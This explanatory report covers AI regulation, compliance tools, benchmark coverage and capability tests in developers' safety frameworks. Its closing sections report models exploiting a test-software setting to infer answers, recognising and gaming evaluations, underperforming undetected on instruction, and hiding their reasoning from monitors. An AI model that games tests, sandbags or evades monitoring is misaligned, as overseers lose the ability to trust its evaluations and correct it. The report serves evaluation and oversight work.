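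Their defence holds only if the limit doesn't push companies into something worse, and Kaplan predicts that it will. Nobody has good evidence yet on how strong that push would be. Companies already have a commercial reason to do as much reinforcement learning as is profitable, so a limit might change their plans less than Kaplan fears. But if they could no longer do pretraining, they would have to use the money and chips they now spend on it for something else, which could include more reinforcement learning.

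Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measurements: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on the third in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as well as on how it oversees AI agents and allocates computing power. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would track the danger more directly, but they would take more judgement to apply, and two rival companies could argue about them for months.

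### A trigger or a limit

Crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations brings a model to the Commission's attention and imposes duties on its provider. It does not prohibit the model, and the provider can contest the classification. The proposed perplexity limit, by contrast, would bar a company from going past it until the company reached the agreed safety milestone.

A number that only triggers scrutiny can be fairly crude, like a name-matching alert at a bank, as long as somebody then examines the case. A number that settles the outcome has to be reliable both when it flags a model and when it clears one, which perplexity is not. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss usually provides "a lower bound on model capabilities" but not an upper one. Low perplexity is therefore a good reason to examine a model closely, but a model with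 high perplexity may still be capable. The same is true of a model trained with little computation. The AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. California's law has no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside its definition however capable it is.

Still, a fixed limit is less open to pressure than a trigger for scrutiny. Scrutiny ends in somebody's judgement, and a company that has spent billions on a model will press hard for a favourable one. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it is at least a concrete measurement. Competitors who distrust each other may reasonably prefer a number they can verify, even a crude one, to a careful assessment they have to take on trust. For now they can't verify OpenAI's perplexity scores either,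 because OpenAI measured them on private code that rivals can't use to test their own models.

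## Benchmarks, standards and compliance software under the EU AI Act

The provider of a general-purpose model that crosses the EU's compute threshold takes on duties defined without numbers. It must evaluate the model with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and protect it with "adequate" cybersecurity. The Act uses similar words for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leave only "acceptable" risk after precautions. Engineers can't test for these words directly, so several layers of documents and software turn them into requirements that engineers can check. EU law gives these layers very different weight.

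### Who decides what "appropriate" means

| Layer | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council | Compliance, since this is the law itself |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | A way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
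| Benchmark suites | Researchers and AI companies | Evidence |
| Compliance checkers | Software vendors | Evidence |

The difference between a harmonised standard and the Code matters when the Commission doubts that a provider is complying. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies, and the Commission has to show otherwise. A provider that follows the Code can offer this as evidence of compliance, but the Commission need not presume that the evidence is sufficient. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

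According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, only the standards bring a presumption of conformity. Commentators already blur this distinction. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes the Code as something providers sign to create "a presumption of compliance". If regulators came to share that reading, the Code would gain, through habit, a legal effect that lawmakers reserved for standards.

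The Code is more specific than the Act but still needs interpreting. Its measures for providers include promoting a healthy risk culture and allocating four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording and purpose of these measures, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the part about responsibilities into a detailed checklist. A checklist helps a company that doesn't know where to begin, but a provider can assign someone to each role without giving any of them enough authority to delay a release.

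Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that amendments published in July expanded the Office's enforcement role.

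The Commission's power to run its own evaluations is especially important because it doesn't have to accept a provider's scores. Martino Lena objects that providers still largely define what counts as a relevant disclosure or an adequate justification. On this view, even if the AI Office saw every document, it could still be checking a provider against criteria the provider chose.

### Sixteen extra months

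The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: duties on general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: most of the Act's other rules began, along with the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.
- 2 December 2026: prohibitions added by the Omnibus began.
- 2 December 2027: rules begin for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring.
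- 2 August 2028: rules begin for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

The rules for areas such as hiring were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published one standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

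The finished standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, and does not set how accurate a hiring tool has to be. A company can have excellent procedures and still sell an inaccurate product. In this respect the standard resembles the grievance procedures that Edelman studied. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the EU has cited it in the Official Journal.

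Bamberger complained that the people who interpret the law inside a compliance tool are invisible to regulators. Standards bodies are easier to identify than a vendor's programmers, but outsiders have trouble following their work too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the AI standards were being written. She asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

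### From Article 15 to a score

In 2024, before the standards were ready, a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, an early attempt to turn the Act's principles into tests for language models. The Decoder suggested that the working groups on general-purpose models could use COMPL-AI's technical reading of the Act as a starting point.

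Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be robust enough for its purpose and to perform consistently throughout its life. In COMPL-AI, robustness includes giving consistent answers when the wording of a question changes slightly. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* explains that COMPL-AI measures this partly with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

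Take a model that an employer uses to shortlist job applicants. A tester puts 100 BoolQ questions to it, adds some spelling mistakes, and asks them again. If 95 answers stay the same, a simple consistency score would be 0.95. (The scoring here is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

Article 15 covers the whole hiring system, including its instructions, its database and any later updates, whereas the test covers only the model on one day. The level the article requires also depends on the system's purpose, and a score of 0.95 may be fine for recommending films but terrible for rejecting applicants. The five changed answers might concern rivers or football, so the employer still doesn't know whether a spelling mistake in a CV keeps someone from getting an interview. The test also doesn't penalise a model for giving the same wrong answer both times.

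Combining the results loses more information. If the model scores 0.95 on consistency and 0.45 on resisting attacks, its average is 0.70, the same as a model that scores 0.70 on both. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, reject a single compliance score because it doesn't show what needs repair.

COMPL-AI's developers treated its scores as relative and proposed no compliance thresholds. But in October 2024, the month of COMPL-AI's release, *AI Companies Are Not Meeting EU AI Act Standards* (Doyle, 2024) reported, from test data obtained by Reuters, that leading models were failing to meet "key European regulatory standards". No harmonised standards existed at the time, and the duties in question did not yet apply. Early news coverage of New York's hiring audits made a similar mistake.

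### What 194,955 questions cover

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code singles out four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how far existing benchmarks test for these.

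The researchers collected all 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which AI companies commonly report. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and tendencies each one tested. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label the whole collection. A question could count towards more than one category.

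| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making up facts (hallucination) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

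On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% reliability. Even this coverage is shallow, because most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, where Prandi and colleagues counted wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations, although a model can get a date wrong because it never learned it.

The totals for whole risks can also mislead. Loss of control had 844 questions, but all except 31 were about "misalignment with human intent", and these mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model that knows these theories may still try to disable its monitoring. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of all the questions because the researchers counted hallucination and bias towards it, but only 0.3% of all the questions tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

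The choice of benchmarks explains part of the result. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests as less relevant to safety, although coding ability matters for cyberattacks and automating AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which they had found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions, and most of those come from the dataset's training material, not the roughly 14,000 questions that researchers normally use to score models. The study still shows that a provider can't meet the Code's demands by reporting the usual benchmarks, however many questions they contain. It does not show that nobody tests for loss of control, and AI developers run their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

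Better-known benchmarks have a more basic problem with validity. A review featured on the European Commission's AI Watch site (European Commission, 2025) covered about 110 studies and found that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure, and that some lack a clear definition of what that is.

Some newer tests examine how AI systems behave instead of how they answer exam questions. The Amsterdam company Aithos developed LARA, which gives AI agents realistic tasks that could trigger duties under the AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The scenarios include psychological profiling and inferring people's emotions. CX Today's *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* reports that the best of 12 models broke the rules in nearly half of the test runs and the worst failed in 93% of the scenarios.

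LARA comes closer to the legal question than a quiz about rivers does. But Aithos chose scenarios that invite violations, so the violation rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The verdicts also depend on how LARA interprets the law. Whether an organisation using an agent has broken the GDPR can depend on its contracts, what it told its customers and who reviewed the output. A test of the model alone can't establish those facts.

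### Software that reads the statute

Another kind of tool assesses compliance directly, without benchmarks. It compares a description of an AI system or a company's conduct with the legal text and reports which articles the company has violated.

AIReg-Bench (2025), from a team that included Marino and Lane, tests how well language models assess compliance with the AI Act. The researchers had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional but plausible AI systems. Legal experts marked whether and how each system violated particular articles of the Act, and the researchers compared language models' verdicts with the experts'. Expert opinion is probably the best benchmark for a law that courts have barely interpreted. However, a model that shares the experts' reading scores well even if a court later rejects that reading. Real documentation would be harder to judge, because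 the people who write it want their system to look compliant.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, have a language model rewrite the law as a program before it sees any cases:

1. GPT-5 turns each provision into code that tests whether the provision applies, whether the company complied, and what follows for other provisions.
2. A second step scores the code from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as logical completeness, and sends it back with comments. This repeats up to ten times.
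3. For each case, the system turns the conditions into specific questions about who acted, what they did, when and where.
4. A small language model answers each question with true, false or unknown, and the program works out the result.

In June 2020, a Korean public agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 outside companies, but it did not disclose the arrangement on its website until October 2021. A language model working without the program cited the disclosure and found no violation. Korean law requires the information to be available at any time. Code-as-Auditor checks timing separately, so it flagged the 16-month gap that the model had missed.

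The researchers tested the method on the AI Act, the GDPR and Korea's data protection law. They report recall (the share of violations found) and F1, which combines it with precision (the share of findings that were right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision can be worked out from the other two. For Korean law, 0.553 × 0.80 ÷ (2 × 0.80 − 0.553) ≈ 0.42.

| | F1 | Recall | Precision (calculated) |
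|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 90.7% | 84.5% | 98% |
| GDPR | 61.2% | 74.7% | 52% |
| Korean law | 55.3% | 80.0% | 42% |

The method beat every rival on F1 under all three laws. Asking the same small model directly for a verdict gave an F1 of 46.0% on the AI Act and 29.4% on Korean law. But well over half of the method's findings against Korean organisations were still wrong. The Korean cases were the most realistic, since they came from 406 decisions by the country's data protection regulator. Even these were tidier than real files, because GPT-5 had condensed each decision into a short summary. The 98% for the AI Act probably reflects simpler, partly synthetic cases, because few real decisions were available.

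Newer models would presumably raise the scores, but they might also reduce the need for the program. On a separate test of American telemarketing rules, Code-as-Auditor got 92.0% of the answers right, while GPT-5 got 90.7% by reasoning only in words.

More worryingly, extra checking eventually made the program worse. When the researchers allowed 14 rounds of revision instead of ten, F1 fell by 1.5 points on the AI Act, 12.7 on the GDPR and 16.3 on Korean law. They think the extra rounds made the reasoning too rigidly deductive and moved it further from real situations.

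One of the five criteria may contribute to this, because it marks down any condition that is vague or lacks a yes-or-no answer. Legislatures use vague terms such as "without delay" or "appropriate" on purpose, so the program can score full marks only by replacing them with something narrower. In another Korean case, the law required notice of a data breach "without delay", and the agency waited four months after the police had reported the breach. That would be a violation on any reading, but if the agency had waited four days, the outcome would have depended on which narrower condition the program used. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their checks establish that the code is well formed, not that it preserves the statute's meaning.

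Code-as-Auditor also gives an organisation the benefit of the doubt when evidence is missing, on the principle that the accuser must prove a violation. That principle suits a prosecution by a regulator, but the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a gap in its documents should count against it. A company that used the tool on its own records could get a clean result because they were incomplete.

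### The case for automated compliance

Human compliance work is slow, expensive and often poor, so some people are optimistic about automating it. Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will bring the cost of most compliance work close to zero. Ohm goes through the AI Act and finds that its duties mostly involve reading, summarising, record-keeping and reporting, which language models do well. The prediction covers only this work, not the cost of changing a product that breaks the law.

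If Ohm is right, small companies would gain the most, because they can't afford the consultants that large ones hire. Governments could also regulate without facing the usual objection that paperwork will crush innovation. Ohm argues that if AI proves too unreliable even for routine compliance work, that is a reason to regulate it more strictly. AI models have improved greatly since 2025, which makes the prediction about paperwork more plausible. But Ohm concedes that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, and the Act's most important words, such as "adequate" and "acceptable", are deliberately ambiguous.

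Marino and Lane go further and argue that compliance will have to be automatic. They cite estimates that following the Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, but they think human review would fail even if it were free. An AI system can combine dozens of models from different suppliers and change every day, so a human assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. New York's yearly audits of hiring software have the same weakness.

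Marino and Lane propose an algorithm with two parts. An "Inspector" continuously checks whether an AI system complies and, if it doesn't, identifies the exact provision violated and the faulty component. A "Mechanic" then repairs the fault, for instance by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, and calls the Inspector again, until the Inspector finds no violation. The algorithm's inputs must be complete, current and verifiable. Marino and Lane consider it especially serious if the Inspector passes a system that breaks the law, because the Mechanic then repairs nothing.

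Their design would correct many real faults faster than any auditor could, but it also builds Goodhart's law into the software. Article 10 of the Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible. An Inspector might estimate the errors by counting records that don't fit the usual pattern, and the Mechanic could lower that estimate by deleting them. In a hiring dataset, those could be the records of people who changed careers or took years off to raise children. The Inspector would then report fewer errors, but a hiring tool trained on the data would be worse at judging such applicants.

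Marino and Lane want researchers to benchmark an Inspector's accuracy before anyone relies on it. This would help, but a benchmark contains systems that people built and described beforehand, while the Mechanic would keep producing new versions chosen because they pass. An Inspector that did well on the benchmark could still misjudge these new versions.

### Laws that wait for a tool

If software will make compliance cheap, a legislature could pass a law now that takes effect once the software exists. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose this in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, and call it an automatability trigger. They make the proposal jointly, although they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI.

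Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and can either raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost. Testing for this takes human experts, whom small firms may not be able to afford. The law would therefore begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

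- could tell whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each;
- was available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that people could easily understand and review.

All the figures are illustrative. The trigger would cap the cost of testing for every firm, and software companies would know that a market was coming. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger: models able to help make pathogens could arrive before a tool able to detect them, so the law would not yet apply when people needed it most.

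The 1% limit on false negatives would also be extremely hard to verify. A test that misses 1% of dangerous models has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching all of n such models. For an official to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the test would have to catch about 300 out of 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Nobody has 300 models known to help untrained people engineer pathogens, and building them would be reckless. The Secretary would have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion, so the trigger would depend on judgement despite its numerical threshold.

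A trigger like this would give toolmakers some say in what the law means, beginning with when it applies. This has already happened by accident in the EU, where lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules when CEN and CENELEC were late with their standards. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the prospect of customers to speed up toolmakers' work, and it probably would for an independent vendor. But the companies best able to build the test may be the AI developers the law would bind, and they would gain if the test did not exist.

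Toolmakers could also influence the law's content. If an untrained person has a 2% chance of success without the model, raising it "by 50%" could mean 3% or 52%. Whoever builds the test has to choose one of these readings, define "untrained" and list the pathogens. The test's error rates depend on an answer key, a set of models that somebody has already classified as dangerous or safe. If the Department of Commerce accepts the vendor's key instead of writing its own, the vendor rather than officials decides what the law means, and the accuracy figures would look just as good.

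O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several possible legal benefits for firms that properly use an approved tool. Inspectors might visit them less often, or the law might create a rebuttable presumption that they complied. The strongest option would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence that the firm took reasonable care, which would block negligence claims. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to firms that mislead or manipulate the software.

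If an approved tool's result created a rebuttable presumption of compliance, similar to the one for harmonised standards, a court could still find that the tool was wrong. Treating the result as conclusive evidence is much riskier. The tool's answer, including any mistakes, would then be the legal standard for a developer that used it honestly, so someone harmed by a model that the tool had wrongly cleared would have no negligence claim against that developer.

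Software can change a legal duty without a legislature's approval. European copyright law lets website owners forbid commercial data mining as long as they do so in a "machine readable" way, which many lawyers took to mean a special file written for computers. Ohm describes a German case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge list of images used to train AI. The Hamburg trial court reasoned that ordinary terms of service could count as machine readable because modern language models can understand them. The remark did not decide the case, which LAION won on another ground. But on that reasoning, a data miner's duties grow as language models improve.

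O'Keefe and Frazier also advise supporters of automated compliance to favour policy proposals that are easier to automate. Toolmakers would then influence a law before it was written. A legislature that took the advice would prefer duties that software can check, such as filing a report or passing a named test, to a duty to keep risks acceptable.

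## Capability tests in AI developers' safety frameworks

The leading AI developers have already set themselves duties that depend on test results. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One of the people who devised the idea explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was meant to make companies develop protections faster. If a company's policy says that a model with a certain ability is unsafe to train without certain protections, its engineers have to finish the protections or delay the model.

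A typical framework works like this:

1. The developer names a harm it fears, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. It describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely.
3. It chooses capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, to stand in for the threshold.
4. It picks a score on each test that would suggest the model has reached the threshold.
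5. It runs the tests, and somebody decides what the results mean.
6. If the model seems to have crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better security against theft.

The tests are proxies because measuring the threshold directly would mean asking beginners to try to make a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can responsibly do. A model's poor result proves little unless the testers tried hard to draw out its full ability, which developers call elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares at least twelve companies' policies and finds that only seven cover elicitation. Eight include conditions for halting development.

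### Biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, and OpenAI assesses them against two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give beginners meaningful help with known severe threats. OpenAI thinks one of the main things holding beginners back is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that people use to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore runs four tests of that skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards published with its release in September, gives these results:

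| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly what a scientist at the 80th percentile scored on the same test. The groups of scientists had 36, 19 and 12 members, and in a group of twelve, the 80th percentile depends on one or two people's scores. The 80% threshold for unwritten knowledge comes from treating the experts' most common answer to each question as correct.

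The thresholds compare the model with experts, but the policy is about what the model could do for a beginner. A model might outscore most virologists on written questions and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. It might also help a beginner a great deal by explaining basics that no expert exam covers.

Astra's adjusted scores exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI said laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion. It also suspects that the last two tests in the table have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would have exceeded one threshold and missed the other, and someone would have had to decide how to interpret the split result.

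The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI looks for signs of this with four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, coming closest on the oldest test, with 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The other three tests are new, and OpenAI says of each that setting a threshold "is difficult". It set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion that Astra isn't Critical therefore depends on how well those experts guessed what score would be alarming.

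### What a refusal proves

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes their dangerous abilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to answer a biology question, testers can't tell from the refusal alone whether it could have answered.

The test of unwritten knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. There are at least three ways to score these answers.

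| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38 ÷ 60 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86% |
| Count them as successes | 54 ÷ 60 | 90% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get what it calls a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Both methods put Astra above the 80% threshold, but counting refusals as failures puts it well below. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 refused questions right. Each question has four options, so guessing on those 16 would have produced about four right answers and a score of 70%.

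Counting refusals as successes makes false positives more likely and false negatives less likely. A false positive means treating a model as dangerous when it isn't. The company then pays for safeguards it didn't need, and biologists with legitimate questions get refusals. A false negative means releasing a dangerous model without enough protection, and the public suffers any harm that results. Preferring false positives is reasonable when a false negative could be catastrophic, but it is a value judgement, because no experiment can determine how much honest research is worth obstructing to avoid missing one dangerous model.

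Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible but objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical one. The objection is weaker here than it would be for a hidden choice, because OpenAI published both scores and anyone who disagrees can use the lower one. It applies better to decisions that leave readers no alternative score to use, such as which tests to run and when to stop testing.

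If stricter safety training makes a model refuse more questions, the adjustment also raises its score, even though the model has learned no more biology. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to this effect. Refusals count as evidence of safety elsewhere in the system card, in tests of whether users can trick the model into helping with an attack. Both uses make sense, but refusing more often can make a model look more dangerous in one table and safer in another.

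Testing a version of the model that has not learned to refuse avoids much of the guesswork. OpenAI used such a version for the Critical tests. This version is an imperfect substitute because its different training can also affect other abilities. On one of those tests, it scored 0.35, while the ordinary model scored 0.40.

### Fixed thresholds and overall judgement

All three leading American developers combine written thresholds with an overall judgement, and Anthropic has moved furthest towards judgement. According to the revision history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, partly because they could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped some numerical requirements, such as using 1% of the computing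 power for elicitation. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. For future models, Anthropic now asks what a "strong argument" for safety would have to show, because it found a fixed list of controls too rigid.

Before the February rewrite, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

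Anthropic's recent decisions about biology show how the argued approach works. Its policy sets one threshold, CB-1, for help with known weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of that decision, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run more tests with human participants. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May.

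*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out that Anthropic protected Mythos 5 against both kinds of misuse even though it judged that the model had crossed only one threshold. This makes a mistaken verdict on CB-2 less dangerous, but it also means that outsiders can no longer use the threshold to predict when Anthropic will add protections. The essay proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks.

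A threshold can contain numbers and still depend mostly on judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company would recognise partly by a doubling in the rate of progress. Gains in AI multiply, so if a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would be without AI's help and whether AI plausibly caused the increase. It revised the wording in April and again in July. Under the July wording, if AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it, the overall pace stays the same and the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue at a steady rate, whereas the threshold is meant to identify runaway acceleration. In a February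 note about an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic (2026) had already said that ruling out that a model had crossed it took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI has kept more of the system of tests and scores, and adds expert judgement to it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had concluded that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. In biology, it concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards because the model had scored below thresholds that the company described as preliminary.

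Google DeepMind (2025) uses tests as an early warning that a model may be approaching a Critical Capability Level. It then assesses the risk more broadly and explicitly decides whether it is acceptable. In April 2026, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level. This is close to the warning system that critics want Anthropic to adopt.

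### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary practice into law. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed the law's compute threshold. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess models against those thresholds, and choose safeguards based on the results. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

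SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers certain kinds of incident, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the law sets no probability of such an incident above which a developer must hold back a model. It also prescribes no test and does not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Under the prohibition, a court could have compared a developer's tests with a legal standard and found them inadequate.

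Both laws make a developer's tests a legal standard in a limited sense. A developer can be in breach if it skips a test it promised in its legally required framework. But passing its own tests gives it no safe harbour, and neither law presumes that a model that passed is safe. The developer can also change the framework, though California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

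This arrangement rewards vague promises, because "we will run these four tests" is much easier to break than "we will assess the risk appropriately". Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI 2026). The company says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

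### Do the tests measure danger?

Richard Ren and co-authors raised an early doubt about safety tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used ordinary benchmarks to score the general capability of a large number of language models, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely in step with it. The Brier score, one measure of whether models know how sure to be, also rewards correct answers, so it improved with general capability, while a measure of calibration alone did not. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its "safety" scores improve, and advertise ordinary progress as progress on safety.

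That criticism applies less to tests of dangerous capabilities, where scores should rise as models become more capable. But something other than the capability being tested can raise or lower a score. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some interim versions of its model used the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true", to work out how many correct answers each question had. Astra scored 100% on a public cybersecurity test, but OpenAI thinks it may have remembered material about old flaws from its training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI added a version of the test that uses only flaws disclosed after the end of the model's training data.

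A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model's written reasoning turns to how somebody will grade or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" when the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

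Counting refusals as successes doesn't help with a model that deliberately gives wrong answers. Astra's 16 refusals were visible, but its six wrong answers could be mistakes or deliberate, and the score would be the same. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform on tests without getting caught. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow instructions about what to put in its written reasoning in 93% of cases, against 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

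These results show that Astra can hide what it is doing, but they are weak evidence that it does so unprompted, because OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra would escape monitoring in practice. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, although a model could also do well on those tests by recognising that it was being tested.

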